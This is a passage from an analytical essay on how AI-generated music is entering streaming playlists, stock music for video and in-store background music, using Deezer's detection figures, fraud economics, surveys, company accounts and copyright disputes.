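Pelly's evidence suggests that Spotify keeps at least part of the saving. The phrase "improved margins" would make little sense otherwise, and one former employee described PFC as "music we benefited from financially". When Spotify stopped paying recording royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams a year, it stated in *Why don’t songs with fewer than 1,000 annual streams earn recording royalties* (2024) that it made no extra money and that the royalty pool stayed the same size. Its help page on functional music gives no such assurance about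 cheaper background tracks.

### Rain, static and washing machines

Streaming services have also changed how they treat noise recordings, which people may play for hours with almost no attention. Spotify's 2023 policy combined a two-minute minimum for noise recordings with a plan to pay a "fraction" of the music rate for each noise stream. Houghton's *Spotify confirms royalty changes, predicts $1B more for (some) artists* cites reports that this would be 20% of the existing level.

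Together, the new rules cut what rain tracks earn per hour from six times as much as songs to less than a third as much. An hour of 30-second rain tracks used to generate 120 royalty-bearing streams, while an hour of three-minute songs generated 20. An hour of two-minute rain tracks now generates 30 streams, which at a 20% rate earn as much as six music streams.

Spotify described the longer minimum as a way to send money back to the royalty pool for "honest hard-working artists" (Taylor, 2023, *Spotify has had enough of people ‘gaming the system’ to make money*). The last column of the example above shows this case. The policy covers white noise, nature sounds, machine noises, sound effects, wordless ASMR (soft sounds such as tapping) and silence. It doesn't cover the piano and ambient music on the mood playlists, where the evidence suggests Spotify keeps some of the saving.

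According to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify could ban white noise podcasts to boost annual profit*, Bloomberg saw an internal Spotify document showing that people were playing white-noise podcasts for 3 million hours a day in January 2023. Spotify's algorithm had been promoting them by accident as part of a push for spoken content. The company considered removing them from its talk feed, blocking new uploads and steering listeners elsewhere, and estimated that this would add $38 million a year to profit. That is about 3.5 cents per hour of listening, which adds up because people leave the sound running for so long. Spotify later said it hadn't gone ahead with the proposal.

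In September 2023, Spotify's French rival Deezer announced with Universal Music Group that it planned to replace "non-artist noise" with its own functional content, which it would leave out of the royalty pool. Noise made up about 2% of Deezer's streams. If the pool stays the same size and those streams no longer count, every other stream earns about 2% more. Universal therefore had a reason to support the plan, even though Deezer would be openly supplying its own background audio, which Spotify has always denied doing.

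*Deezer’s New Model Involves Deleting “Non-Artist” Content, But Where is the Line?* says the boundary between noise and music isn't always clear. It lists "gamma waves for studying" among the things Deezer reportedly planned to replace. By March 2024, Deezer had removed more than 26 million tracks, or over 13% of its catalogue, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Deezer has deleted 26m ‘useless’ tracks since it launched artist-centric model*. These included noise, tracks that nobody had played for a year, and "fake artists". Deezer was removing these invented artists in the same period that Spotify was defending pseudonyms as normal practice.

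Deezer's new payment system also depends partly on who chooses the music. It gives extra weight to songs that listeners actively look for, to reduce "the economic influence of algorithmic programming". A song can therefore earn more when a listener searches for it than when an algorithm plays it, even if it is background music both times.

### Have AI tracks entered the playlists?

Pelly argues that mood playlists prepared the way for AI music because they led listeners to care about the playlist and forget the artist. This is plausible, but the PFC case can't confirm it. Listeners who accepted unfamiliar pianists may not accept generated piano music, especially if Spotify labels it. The cheaper tracks also came from trained musicians, so the success of those tracks isn't evidence of the quality of AI music.

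AI tracks have appeared on Spotify's recommendation feeds and, very probably, on its official playlists. In 2025, songs by the AI band The Velvet Sundown reached users' Discover Weekly feeds, which Spotify's software compiles, and popular third-party playlists. Spotify said in NPR's report on the band that it didn't police the tools artists used. The website SlopTracker now looks for suspected AI music on the playlists that Spotify's editors curate. In July 2026, 404 Media's *Spotify's AI Problem Is So Bad Random People Are Stepping In* reported the site's estimate that these tracks were taking $0.1188 a second from human artists.

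Over a year, that comes to about $3.7 million, or roughly half of what Firefly alone was earning when Dagens Nyheter investigated it. The estimate could easily be too high or too low, because AI detectors sometimes flag human music and can miss AI music that someone has remastered. According to Interspace Music's *Spotify Faces Growing Scrutiny Over AI Music as Third-Party Trackers Emerge*, nobody has independently verified SlopTracker's financial method, and the site removed one act after receiving a cease-and-desist notice. The total also doesn't separate sleep and study playlists from the rest. Slime Dot, one of the best-known suspected cases, is an R&B singer with an invented public persona, which is very different from anonymous piano music.

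Spotify then changed its policy, announcing in August 2026 an "AI Persona" badge for the profiles of fully AI-generated artists. Stereogum's *Spotify Announces Badge For "AI Personas," Will Exclude Their Music From Recommendations* (2026) reported that the company would keep their music out of editorial and algorithmic recommendations. The rule was due to start in mid-September, and Spotify said it would review profiles itself instead of relying on artists to identify themselves. By October, it had excluded 50 million tracks from recommendations as AI slop and spam, although Holt (2026), in *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem*, pointed out that it hadn't necessarily deleted them.

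Spotify has barred openly AI-generated artists but still accepts cheap human music under invented names. This conflicts with the simplest version of the prediction, which implies that AI should do well on mood playlists because listeners give them little attention, use them for a practical purpose and leave the choice of tracks to someone else. In *Music platforms are betting on human slop*, Geudens (2026) objects that such rules protect a class of producers instead of serving listeners' taste. Whether or not that criticism is fair, the rules show that the company running a playlist can block AI music even when its listeners might not notice the difference.

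But the ban probably costs Spotify very little, because AI tracks save it money only if they earn a reduced royalty. In the example above, replacing the half-rate supplier with AI music that earned no royalties would free up another $35. Spotify hasn't announced any such arrangement, and we can't tell from its current policy whether it would turn down a good enough offer.

AI music could also reach the playlists through the production companies that already supply them. Suppose one of these companies generates a piano track and releases it under a pseudonym it has used for years. If it hides this from Spotify, it still collects its usual royalty but no longer has to pay a composer. Spotify's costs and the name on the playlist stay the same. Outsiders would struggle to spot the change, because many of these profiles never showed who made the music.

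## Deezer's count of AI-generated music

A recording often shows whether a person or a program made the music, even when the artist profile doesn't. Deezer has scanned the tracks it receives for signs of AI since January 2025. By October 2026, it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days. These tracks drew only 1–3% of streams, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), and up to 85% of AI streams in 2025 were fraudulent. These figures are good evidence about supply but much weaker evidence about background listening, because Deezer keeps AI music out of the places where background listeners would be most likely to hear it.

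### What Deezer detects

Generative models leave small artifacts in the audio they produce that rarely occur in real recordings. People usually can't hear these artifacts, but software can detect them. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) explains that each model leaves different artifacts, so the company's detector can also identify which program made a track. Deezer says the detector misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. Deezer counts only fully AI-generated music, so a band's recording polished with AI shouldn't appear in the totals.

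Wu, Passananti and colleagues (2026) at the University of Chicago tested four detectors in *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming* and found that only variants of Deezer's were accurate. Compressing a track or shifting its pitch easily fooled even these, until the team retrained the detector to cope with such changes. Deezer acknowledges the problem, and told The Guardian that uploaders can use special tools to remove the traces of AI (Houghton, 2026, *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers*). The tracks Deezer misses are unlikely to be a random sample, because a production company passing off generated piano music as a composer's work has a much stronger reason to hide the traces than a hobbyist does.

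The table shows Deezer's count from the start. The early figures come from Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer* and The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). The later ones come from Deezer (2025), Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*, The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026) and Deezer's July 2026 release. The last column is calculated from the other two.

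| Date | AI tracks a day | Share of deliveries | Implied other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | Over 50% at peak | About 90,000 |

AI deliveries grew ninefold in a year and a half, while deliveries of everything else stayed at roughly 90,000 a day. (The September dip may be due to rounding, since Deezer said "over 30,000".) So AI tracks have added to human ones, with no sign yet that musicians are releasing less, though these counts don't measure what musicians earn. The October 2026 release gives almost the same daily figure as the July one, so either growth has stalled or Deezer hadn't updated the number.

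Other services report similar proportions, as we would expect, since the same distributors send music to all of them. In April 2026, Apple Music said that more than a third of the tracks it received were "100% AI". Tidal put the share at more than 43% over three months in late 2026, shortly before it was due to ban AI-generated music.

### How fake streams earn money

In streaming fraud, someone uploads tracks and uses bots to play them. Pro rata payment makes this profitable because royalties rise with the number of plays.

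Suppose 10,000 subscribers each put $7 into the royalty pool and play 300 tracks every month. A fraudster opens one more account, also paying $7 into the pool, and uses software to play 30-second clips of their own tracks day and night. The account generates 86,400 streams a month, which is 2.8% of the total, and earns about $1,960. Almost all of that comes out of other musicians' royalties. Under user-centric payment, the same account could earn back at most its own $7.

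A service would easily spot an account like this, so a careful fraudster spreads the fake plays across many accounts and tracks. That takes a lot of music, which AI supplies very cheaply. Wu and colleagues estimate that a song from Suno or Udio, the two leading commercial generators, costs less than two cents. The law firm Venable (2026) argues that abundant AI music is dangerous mainly because it changes incentives, and describes a guilty plea in the United States over a scheme involving hundreds of thousands of AI songs.

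Fraudulent streams aren't evidence of listeners' taste, because nobody is listening. Bots will play any kind of track, so a million fake plays of an AI piano track don't show that people accept AI piano music. But musicians can still lose income to AI tracks that nobody has heard, because every successful fraud leaves less money for everyone else, as WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, points out.

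Deezer says it removes the fraudulent streams it detects from the royalty pool. It also says it is "evident" that people upload AI tracks mainly for fraud, but its figures don't establish this. Even if 85% of AI streams are fake, a few bot operators could be responsible for nearly all the fake ones, and most uploaders could be hobbyists with no audience. Wu and colleagues found that fewer than 3% of AI artists on Spotify had together released more tracks than all the others combined.

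Most streaming fraud on Deezer doesn't seem to involve AI music. Fraud made up 8% of Deezer's streams in 2025. Even if AI tracks drew 3% of streams and 85% of those were fake, they would account for only 2.55 of those 8 percentage points, or about a third of the fraud. The rest went to tracks that Deezer hadn't identified as AI.

### How much genuine listening is left

We can estimate AI's share of genuine listening by removing the fraudulent streams from both AI music and the total:

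> genuine AI share = s(1 − f) / (1 − F)

Here *s* is AI's share of all streams, *f* is the fraudulent share of AI streams, and *F* is the fraudulent share of all streams. With *f* at 85% and *F* at 8%, the result is 0.16% if *s* is 1% and 0.49% if *s* is 3%. So between about one in 600 and one in 200 genuine streams on Deezer goes to a track that Deezer recognises as AI.

This estimate assumes that the 1–3% includes fraudulent streams, as Deezer's wording suggests, and that Deezer is good at telling bots from people. It also combines the 1–3%, which was still Deezer's figure in October 2026, with two fraud rates for 2025. The "up to 85%" could be a peak rather than an average. With a rate of 70% instead, the range would be 0.33% to 0.98%. Undetected AI tracks would raise it further, but even if they had as many genuine streams as the detected ones, AI's share would still be below 2%.

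The trend in genuine listening is less clear. In September 2025, Deezer's *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025) reported that AI music made up about 0.5% of streams and that up to 70% of those streams were fraudulent. If 70% were, genuine AI listening was about 0.15% of all streams. The newer figures give 0.15% to 0.45%, so genuine listening could have stayed flat or as much as tripled while daily AI uploads tripled.

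Apple Music and Qobuz have also published enough for a comparison. AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music* quotes Oliver Schusser, the head of Apple Music, on AI's share of usage. Qobuz, a small French service for audiophiles, gave its figures when it introduced an AI label in September 2026.

| Service | AI share of streams | Fraudulent share of AI streams | Genuine AI streams as a share of all streams |
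|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer, September 2025 | 0.5% | Up to 70% | 0.15% |
| Deezer, October 2026 | 1–3% | Up to 85% (in 2025) | 0.15% to 0.45% |
| Apple Music, April 2026 | Under 0.5% | Not published | Under 0.5% |
| Qobuz, September 2026 | 0.38% | 60% | 0.15% |

Apple and Qobuz both built their own detection systems, so shared software doesn't explain why the three companies agree. The companies may define fraud differently, though. AllHipHop's *Apple Music Raises Fraud Penalties After 2B Fake Streams* puts fraud at under 0.5% of Apple's streams, compared with 8% on Deezer. Apple has no free tier and imposes large fines for fraud, which could explain much of the gap, but it might also catch a smaller share of fake streams.

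Spotify has published no comparable number. ZME Science's *Spotify concedes AI is flooding its platform* reported that in September 2025 Spotify described engagement with AI-generated music as "minimal". Spotify said it had removed 75 million spam tracks of all kinds by then, but it didn't say how many were AI-generated. EconoTimes' *Sennheiser Chairman Sees AI as a Tool, Not a Substitute for Musicians* (2026) notes that Spotify later reported excluding 50 million tracks from recommendations, again without saying how many were AI-generated.

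AI music makes up half of uploads to Deezer but half a percent of listening. This gap doesn't show that people have rejected it, because new tracks compete with everything ever recorded, and most new human tracks also find hardly any listeners. A fairer test would compare AI tracks with tracks by unknown human musicians from the same month, but Deezer hasn't published that comparison.

### Deezer's rules lower its own figures

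Deezer excludes the AI tracks it detects from its editorial playlists and algorithmic recommendations. In its July release, Deezer says AI tracks get a small share of streams "because" of this policy, which works by "drastically limiting their organic reach". The low share is therefore partly a result of Deezer's decision.

Deezer's figures are poorly suited to testing the prediction about background music. Someone who plays an official sleep playlist on Deezer shouldn't hear any AI track that the company has detected, so AI music has to reach people in other ways, such as search, outside links and playlists made by users. The genuine AI streams that remain probably come disproportionately from people who chose the song themselves. AI was supposed to reach inattentive listeners first, through music chosen for them, and Deezer has closed off that route. Qobuz has done much the same by leaving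 discovery to human editors who don't select AI music.

Spotify offers a better test of whether AI music can find listeners, because it didn't announce a similar exclusion until August 2026. Wu and colleagues used a list of Spotify tracks that reportedly covered 99% of the catalogue as of July 2025, along with recommendation links they collected up to May 2026. They matched 40.7 million tracks released since the start of 2024 to Deezer's AI labels. About 93% of the AI tracks had few or no plays, and Spotify rarely recommended them. This suggests that AI music can struggle to find listeners even when a platform hasn't announced an exclusion.

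However, the 93% is a share of tracks, not of listening, so the other 7% could include acts with large audiences. According to Houghton, a leaked report from a major record company found unlabelled AI tracks with millions of plays across the main streaming services.

Deezer also has a commercial interest in these numbers. It has licensed its detector to other companies since January 2026 (Music Business Worldwide, *60,000 AI tracks hit Deezer daily*), and more AI music makes the detector easier to sell. In its press releases, Deezer also repeats a forecast that nearly 25% of creators' revenue will be at risk by 2028, far more than AI's share of genuine streams on Deezer. The upload figures still look sound, since Apple and Tidal report similar ones and the leaked report rated Deezer the most consistent at labelling. The larger worry is that the listening figures may not generalise far, since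 Deezer had 9.7 million subscribers in late 2025, according to LexisNexis, while Spotify has more than 750 million users.

### One AI track in a playlist

In November 2026, Deezer published a figure that seems to support the opposite conclusion. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the accompanying survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none, which isn't surprising if most people can't recognize AI songs by ear.

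Deezer measured the two percentages in different groups. If both applied to the same people, at least 31% would have an AI track without realising it. Deezer's new subscribers may also be unusual, because someone who finds AI music in a playlist has a reason to move to a service that labels it. Deezer encourages this with a free tool that scans playlists on rival services, which Dent (2026) reported in June in *Deezer now helps users find AI music on other streaming platforms*.

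A single track is also a very weak measure of use. Suppose a subscriber has *n* tracks saved, and each has the same independent probability *p* of being AI. The chance of having at least one AI track is:

> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For someone with 500 saved tracks, this reaches 57% when *p* is only 0.17%, or about one track in 600. That is at the low end of the estimate for AI's share of genuine listening on Deezer, so the two findings are compatible. AI tracks probably cluster in some people's playlists, so the average share would have to be higher than 0.17% to produce the same 57%. Deezer could settle this by publishing the average share of AI tracks per library and how often people play them.

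False alarms could account for a small part of the result. If Deezer wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 human-made tracks, about 5% of people with 500 such tracks would appear to have an AI track.

The finding does show that AI music has reached many people who don't think they have any, but we can't tell whether they heard it on a sleep playlist, saved it because they loved it, or added someone else's playlist and never played that track.

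### No breakdown by genre or mood

To test the prediction directly, we would need AI's share of genuine streams for different kinds of music and playlists, such as sleep sounds, study beats, pop and rap, and ideally whether the listener or the service picked each track. No streaming service appears to have published such a breakdown.

Deezer researcher Manuel Moussallam told NPR that his team had wondered whether AI music was a new niche genre, or whether young people in particular would switch to it. Michigan Public (2025) reported that neither had happened as of August 2025. This is weak evidence against the idea that AI music is concentrated in one part of the market, but Moussallam gave no figures by genre, and Deezer had already removed AI tracks from its curated playlists.

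Other research describes what people make with AI. Wu and colleagues found that AI artists release music in many genres, hoping for a hit. *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music* (2025) studies the prompts, lyrics and tags behind songs from Suno and Udio. We can't learn what people listen to from the genres that AI artists release or the prompts that users type.

Some anecdotal evidence supports the prediction. Donaldson (2026), in *Spotify Doesn't Want to Get Rid of the AI Slop*, complains that it has become difficult to find lo-fi music to work to that isn't full of AI tracks. But Donaldson noticed and disliked the AI tracks even while using the music as background, which counts somewhat against the claim that inattentive listeners won't care.

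Deezer's overall figures set a rough upper limit on AI's share of functional music, which makes up perhaps 3% to 4% of audio streams across all services. If Deezer is typical and every genuine AI stream there went to functional music, AI would have taken between 4% and 16% of that category, or up to about a third if the fraud rate is 70%. But the same totals are also consistent with AI having taken none of it, if all the genuine streams went to AI singers whose songs people looked up by name.

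## Stock music for video, advertising and shops

Unlike streaming subscribers, video producers and shop owners save money by switching to cheaper music. They also choose it for viewers and shoppers, who rarely learn who made it. If cost and who chooses the music matter as much as how closely people listen, AI should replace human music here sooner than on streaming services.

### How production music is made and sold

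Production music usually starts with a brief. A library might ask a composer for ten cheerful tracks, each about two minutes long, for use in technology adverts. The composer delivers several versions of each, such as a 30-second edit and a mix that leaves out the melody so it can play behind a voice. The library tags the tracks by mood, tempo and instruments and adds them to its catalogue. Months or years later, a video editor searches for something like "warm, acoustic, no vocals", tries a few results with the footage and licenses one.

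Buyers pay for music in several ways, and each gives them a different reason to switch to AI. Performance royalties go through collecting societies, which license music on behalf of many songwriters or performers and pass the fees on to them.

| Arrangement | What the buyer pays | What the composer gets | What the buyer saves with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-track fee | A price for each track and use | Usually a share of the fee | The fee, every time |
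| Subscription | A regular price for the whole catalogue | A share of revenue, an upfront payment or both | Nothing until the buyer cancels |
| Performance royalty | A broadcaster or venue pays a collecting society | Money when the music is broadcast or played in public | Often nothing for the video's producer |
| Buyout | One payment in place of later royalties | A fixed sum | The whole payment |

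Many companies combine these arrangements. Epidemic Sound, whose tracks replaced Brian Eno's on Spotify's Ambient Chill playlist, sells subscriptions to a catalogue of more than 55,000 tracks. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, the company owns all the rights to these tracks and pays musicians an upfront fee plus half of the royalties.

This music was already very cheap before AI. Videos with Epidemic's tracks get over 3 billion views a day on YouTube and TikTok, and the company's revenue in 2025 was 1.83 billion Swedish kronor, or roughly $180 million. Even counting its income from other sources, such as streaming services, that averages less than $20 per 100,000 views. An AI song costs far less to generate (under two cents, by Wu and colleagues' estimate), but a buyer can save at most what they were already paying.

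Subscriptions further weaken the case for switching to AI. Someone who pays $200 a year for a library and makes 100 videos spends $2 per video on music. If they use AI to generate the music for 30 of them, they save nothing, because the subscription costs the same. They save the $200 only when AI can cover nearly everything they need. AI could therefore replace a lot of library music in finished videos before libraries lose much revenue, and then many subscribers could cancel at about the same time.

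### Speed and legal safety

Video producers care about time as well as price. Epidemic says that adding music and sound to a video of one to three minutes can take up to five hours. At $30 an hour, five hours of work costs $150, which is likely far more than the music costs. A generator that produced a suitable track on the first attempt would save most of that time.

But AI can also save time for people who use human music. In November 2025, Epidemic launched Studio, which analyses an uploaded video and drafts a soundtrack from the company's human-made catalogue within seconds. Epidemic has put the tool inside Adobe Premiere Pro and DaVinci Resolve, two widely used editing programs. If software can find a good existing track as quickly as it can generate a new one, AI music loses much of its speed advantage.

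Producers also want to avoid copyright trouble. Music Connection's *BERKLEE STUDY REVEALS VIDEO HAS BECOME ESSENTIAL TO MUSIC CAREERS* reports that 86.6% of respondents to a 2026 Berklee College of Music survey faced barriers when they tried to use popular music in videos. Cost was the most common barrier, at 42.9%, but about a third mentioned confusing licences and about as many mentioned copyright claims.

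Some music in online video is more than interchangeable background, though. In the same survey, 83.7% of respondents had at some point picked a trending sound first and then shaped a video around it. A generated track can replace the quiet guitar under a cooking tutorial, where the producer needs something pleasant that won't cause problems for the video, but it can't replace a song that viewers are supposed to recognise.

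### YouTube's built-in generator

YouTube offers AI music to creators whose videos draw copyright claims. Its Content ID system compares uploaded videos with a database of recordings, and a song's owner can then block a matching video or claim its advertising income. On 1 May 2026, YouTube added a Create button to its tool for replacing music in published videos. The button generates four royalty-free instrumental tracks, and replacing the claimed song with one of them clears the claim, according to Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube creators hit by music copyright claims can now replace tracks*. The button was first available to desktop users in the United States, and YouTube planned a global launch for later that year.

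YouTube had already introduced Music Assistant in April 2025, which lets members of its Partner Program generate instrumentals from a text description. These creators can now get passable background music that is cleared for use on YouTube without leaving the site or paying anyone else.

The Create button mostly replaces commercial songs that creators had used without permission. The song's owner loses whatever a copyright claim would have earned, and the creator keeps the advertising income. Music libraries lose indirectly, because fear of claims is one of the main reasons creators subscribe to them. Uppbeat's *YouTube's new AI-generated music tool can save a copyright-claimed video* calls the tool "not a long-term fix", but Uppbeat is a music library and wants creators to license its tracks before they publish.

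Video makers also had free music before generative AI. In the Berklee survey, 41.4% used the YouTube Audio Library, which offers free tracks, and 34.6% used the music built into their editing app. AI music saves these people no money, though it can fit their videos better or be more convenient.

### How many creators use AI music?

Berklee's *In Sync* survey provides the most specific evidence that AI music has reached finished videos. Of its 1,003 respondents, 32.7% said they had used AI-generated music as the final audio track in published content.

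The figure counts anyone who has ever used AI music in a video, so it doesn't show that AI supplies a third of the music in online videos. If everyone in a group had made 40 videos, and each video had a 1% chance of using AI music, about 33% of the group would have used it at least once. When asked where they get music for videos, only 19% of respondents mentioned generative AI tools, while 30% mentioned personal music collections.

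The sample also limits what we can conclude. The research firm Praxia Insights recruited people through LinkedIn and Facebook groups and two online survey services, and paid them $5 each. Video creators made up 51.9% of the sample and musicians 36.5%. Of the musicians, 26.2% used AI for full backing tracks in finished work, and some of them may have been replacing their own work instead of someone else's. Only 1.9% of respondents, or about 19 people, worked in music supervision (choosing and clearing music for film, television and advertising). The survey therefore mainly covers social media, and we can learn little from it about big productions.

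Adobe supported the study and sells editing software and generative AI tools, so it benefits if people see AI music as normal. Praxia ran the recruitment and analysis, and didn't tell participants who the client was. That makes deliberate bias less likely, but the sample may still be unrepresentative.

Among the creators surveyed, 91.5% of those who worked full-time used AI-generated music in video in some way, compared with 55.6% of those just starting out. This was the survey's most surprising result, since we might have expected beginners with no money to switch before professionals. Full-time creators make more videos, so they have more chances to try AI even once, but they also have more to gain from saving an hour on each video.

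Interspace Music's *Uppbeat Creator Report 2026* says that only 6.7% of 1,792 creative professionals found fully AI-generated content acceptable, although nearly 60% were willing to use AI tools in their work. Uppbeat's and Adobe's results seem to conflict, but they are compatible because someone can object to a video made entirely by AI and still put an AI track under their own footage. The two companies also have opposite commercial interests.

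### Have libraries lost business?

Over 70% of the top 300 YouTube channels in the United States use Epidemic Sound, so if creators were abandoning human music in large numbers, we would expect to see it in the company's accounts. Its revenue grew by 29% in 2024, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Epidemic Sound’s revenues jumped 29% to $181.6m in 2024*. In 2025, revenue fell by 5% in kronor but grew by 3% excluding exchange rate effects.

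This sudden slowdown could be a sign of displacement. Epidemic blames exchange rates and a change in how YouTube shares out royalties when people use music without a licence. But the weak 3% figure already excludes exchange rates, and the YouTube change explains some of the slowdown. Epidemic says its subscription revenue grew, but it doesn't say how many customers it lost to AI. Its annual report lists competition from generative AI among its main risks.

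Growth then recovered to 10% in the first half of 2026 and 14% in the second quarter, again excluding exchange rates, according to Epidemic Sound's *Epidemic Group publishes 2025 Annual and Sustainability Report* (2026). Both business customers and individual creators contributed. The second quarter began a month before YouTube launched its Create button. These figures show no sign of a collapse, but they aren't a pure measure of demand for human music, because some of the growth may have come from Epidemic's new AI tools.

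Epidemic also kept buying new music. It spent 111 million kronor in 2025, about 3% less than the 115 million it spent the year before. A fall that small could have many explanations.

Smaller libraries and their composers may be doing worse than the market leader. In *Is composing library / production music still a profitable path*, Monkeyman99 asked other library composers about the state of the trade, and several described falling income. Mark Petrie blamed subscription sites for wiping out most of the low-paid work, and another composer said that too many tracks were already driving down returns before AI arrived. These are only a few composers' opinions, but they fit the price figures. Cheap music made by people had already caused much of the harm that is now expected from AI.

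### Shops, restaurants and gyms

Shops and restaurants face a cost that YouTubers don't, because playing a song to customers counts as a public performance. The business generally needs permission from the rights holders even if it has bought the recording. Justia's *Playing Music in Stores or Restaurants* explains that American collecting societies monitor businesses for infringement. In the Netherlands, one society collects for songwriters and another for performers and record labels, while in Britain a single licence covers both groups.

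Startle, a supplier of music to businesses, lists examples of British fees for 2026, before tax. *'Functional, not for the charts'* (Brouwers, 2026) gives a rough range for the Netherlands. The American average comes from the National Restaurant Association, as quoted in Slashdot's *Restaurants, Bars Say They're Getting Squeezed by Rising Music Licensing Costs*. The Philippine range comes from the news site radar.ph.

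| Business | Yearly cost of music licences |
|---|---|
| British office with up to 4 staff | £168.71 |
| British shop with an audible area of up to 50 square metres | £235.50 |
| Dutch gym, café, hotel or shop | Hundreds or thousands of euros per location |
| American restaurant | $4,500 on average |
| Small Philippine business | ₱9,000 to over ₱20,000 |

Sellers of AI music promise to remove these fees. Collecting societies charge for their members' works, and a wholly generated track has no human songwriter or performer who could be a member. The Dutch society BumaStemra won't register such tracks or collect royalties for them. A shop that plays only such tracks can therefore argue that it owes the society nothing. A chain that pays €500 a year at each of 700 shops would save €350,000 a year, minus the price of the AI service.

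*Retail chains turn to AI-generated music, sparking fears for artists' income* (Belga) reported that the DIY chain Brico and the supermarket Carrefour had begun to replace ordinary background music with AI tracks in Belgium, where Carrefour has about 700 stores. *Will all music heard in stores soon be AI?* (Neerman, 2025) reported that only some of those stores had switched by October 2025, but that the French parent group planned to move entirely to AI music between 2026 and 2028. If it does, this will be one of the clearest cases of AI replacing human music.

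Several suppliers now specialise in this market. The Italian company M-Cube, whose main customers are luxury shops, began using AI music for their in-store radio (invidis, *Italian Solutions Provider M-Cube Now Using AI-Generated Music For In-Store Radio*, 2025). Tonada, a Swedish start-up run by a former Spotify engineering lead, launched publicly in May 2026 with customers including the restaurant chain Hawaii Poké (Wieduwilt, *Last.fm founder backs Tonada, an AI startup selling royalty-free in-store music*). The Dutch start-up YourNeuroTune sells to gyms and is adding catalogues for hospitality and retail. It makes one catalogue for each type of business, so every new track goes to all the customers in that sector at once.

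Many of the songs that shops play were hits made for close listening, so music doesn't need a functional purpose to be exposed to AI. It can be exposed when someone other than the listener chooses it and has to pay for it. We can't separate the effect of delegated choice from that of low attention here, because shoppers neither choose the music nor listen to it closely. The luxury shops are weak evidence that attention isn't decisive, since they presumably care more than a petrol station about how their music sounds.

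Shops can also avoid the fees without AI. Bira (2026), a trade body for independent British retailers, promotes Background Sounds, a service whose artists don't register with the collecting societies and instead earn money by licensing their music for video. Bira says the service saves shops an average of 70%. At that rate, the small shop in the table would pay about £71 a year instead of £235.50, so even free AI music would save it only another £71. Much of the benefit that sellers attribute to AI therefore comes from leaving the collecting societies.

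Background Sounds had also attracted fewer than 1,000 businesses in five years, so a large percentage saving isn't enough to make most shops switch. Sam Jansen, a co-founder of YourNeuroTune, told Brouwers that the main obstacle is awareness, because most owners have never questioned their music licence. That may be true of a busy café owner, but a supermarket group with a purchasing department is much more likely to notice the saving, which could explain why chains have moved first.

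The losses will also reach many musicians who don't write background music. PPL PRS, which sells the British licence, says the societies often use market surveys to estimate what small businesses play, because they can't get a list of tracks from each one. A shop that stops paying therefore reduces a pool of money that many musicians share. Research for the Belgian society Sabam suggests that songwriters there could lose 25% to 28% of their income from public music use if AI music became standard. Belga's opening paragraph reports this as a quarter of their whole income, which would be a much larger loss. Sabam, an interested party, paid for the estimate, which describes a possible scenario rather than losses to date.

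Sabam also says that shops in neighbouring countries have started to bring back human music for the wellbeing of staff and customers. Belga's report doesn't name any of these shops, so it is hard to know how common this is. Still, staff hear a shop's music as well as customers, and a cashier hears it all day, while a customer may hear it for ten minutes without noticing.

### Legal doubts

A buyer who switches to AI takes on legal risk that is hard to estimate, as two disputes show. On 31 July 2026, a Munich court ruled for the German collecting society GEMA against Suno. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, Suno had trained its model on six well-known songs, including "Forever Young", and the model could reproduce them in response to fairly simple prompts. The court held that the model had memorised the songs, that this counted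 as copying, and that the copyright exception for text and data mining didn't cover it. The judgment isn't final, and Suno was considering an appeal.

The second dispute is about YourNeuroTune, a company that resells AI music. On 24 November, BumaStemra gave it until noon the next day to stop selling music made with Suno or face a lawsuit, according to *BumaStemra threatens YourNeuroTune over Suno-made AI background music* (Boles, 2026). BumaStemra had not sued by 26 November, and YourNeuroTune was still selling. No Dutch court has decided whether a reseller is responsible for how someone else trained a model. Michiel Laan, a BumaStemra director, objected that the company profits from members' work while asking customers "to stop paying those same artists" (Darroch, 2026, *AI music platform facing legal action from recording artists*).

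YourNeuroTune checks its tracks for similarity to existing songs and says it uses only models "under commercial licence". The checks should reduce the risk of selling an accidental copy of a hit, but they don't address BumaStemra's main complaint, that Suno trained on songs without paying for them. A licence to use a model commercially is also not a licence for the songs it was trained on. If BumaStemra won, a café that had relied on the promise of fee-free music might face a bill too.

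The risk of a copyright dispute matters more when the buyer has more to lose. Suppose a company spends $20,000 on an advert, including $50 for a library track. A $1 AI track would save it $49. If a dispute would make the whole advert unusable, the switch is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a dispute by less than about 1 in 400. For a hobbyist saving the same $49 on a $200 video, the limit is about 1 in 4. We should therefore expect makers of cheap videos to switch to AI music before makers of expensive ones, even if people watch both equally closely.

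An indemnity, which is a seller's promise to cover the buyer's losses if someone sues, can shift the risk to the seller. But it protects the buyer only if the seller can pay, and a small start-up may not be able to cover a large claim. Libraries of human-made music can offer more certainty because they know who made each track. Epidemic's main argument against companies that sell only AI music is that they can't give big brands and platforms the legal certainty they need.

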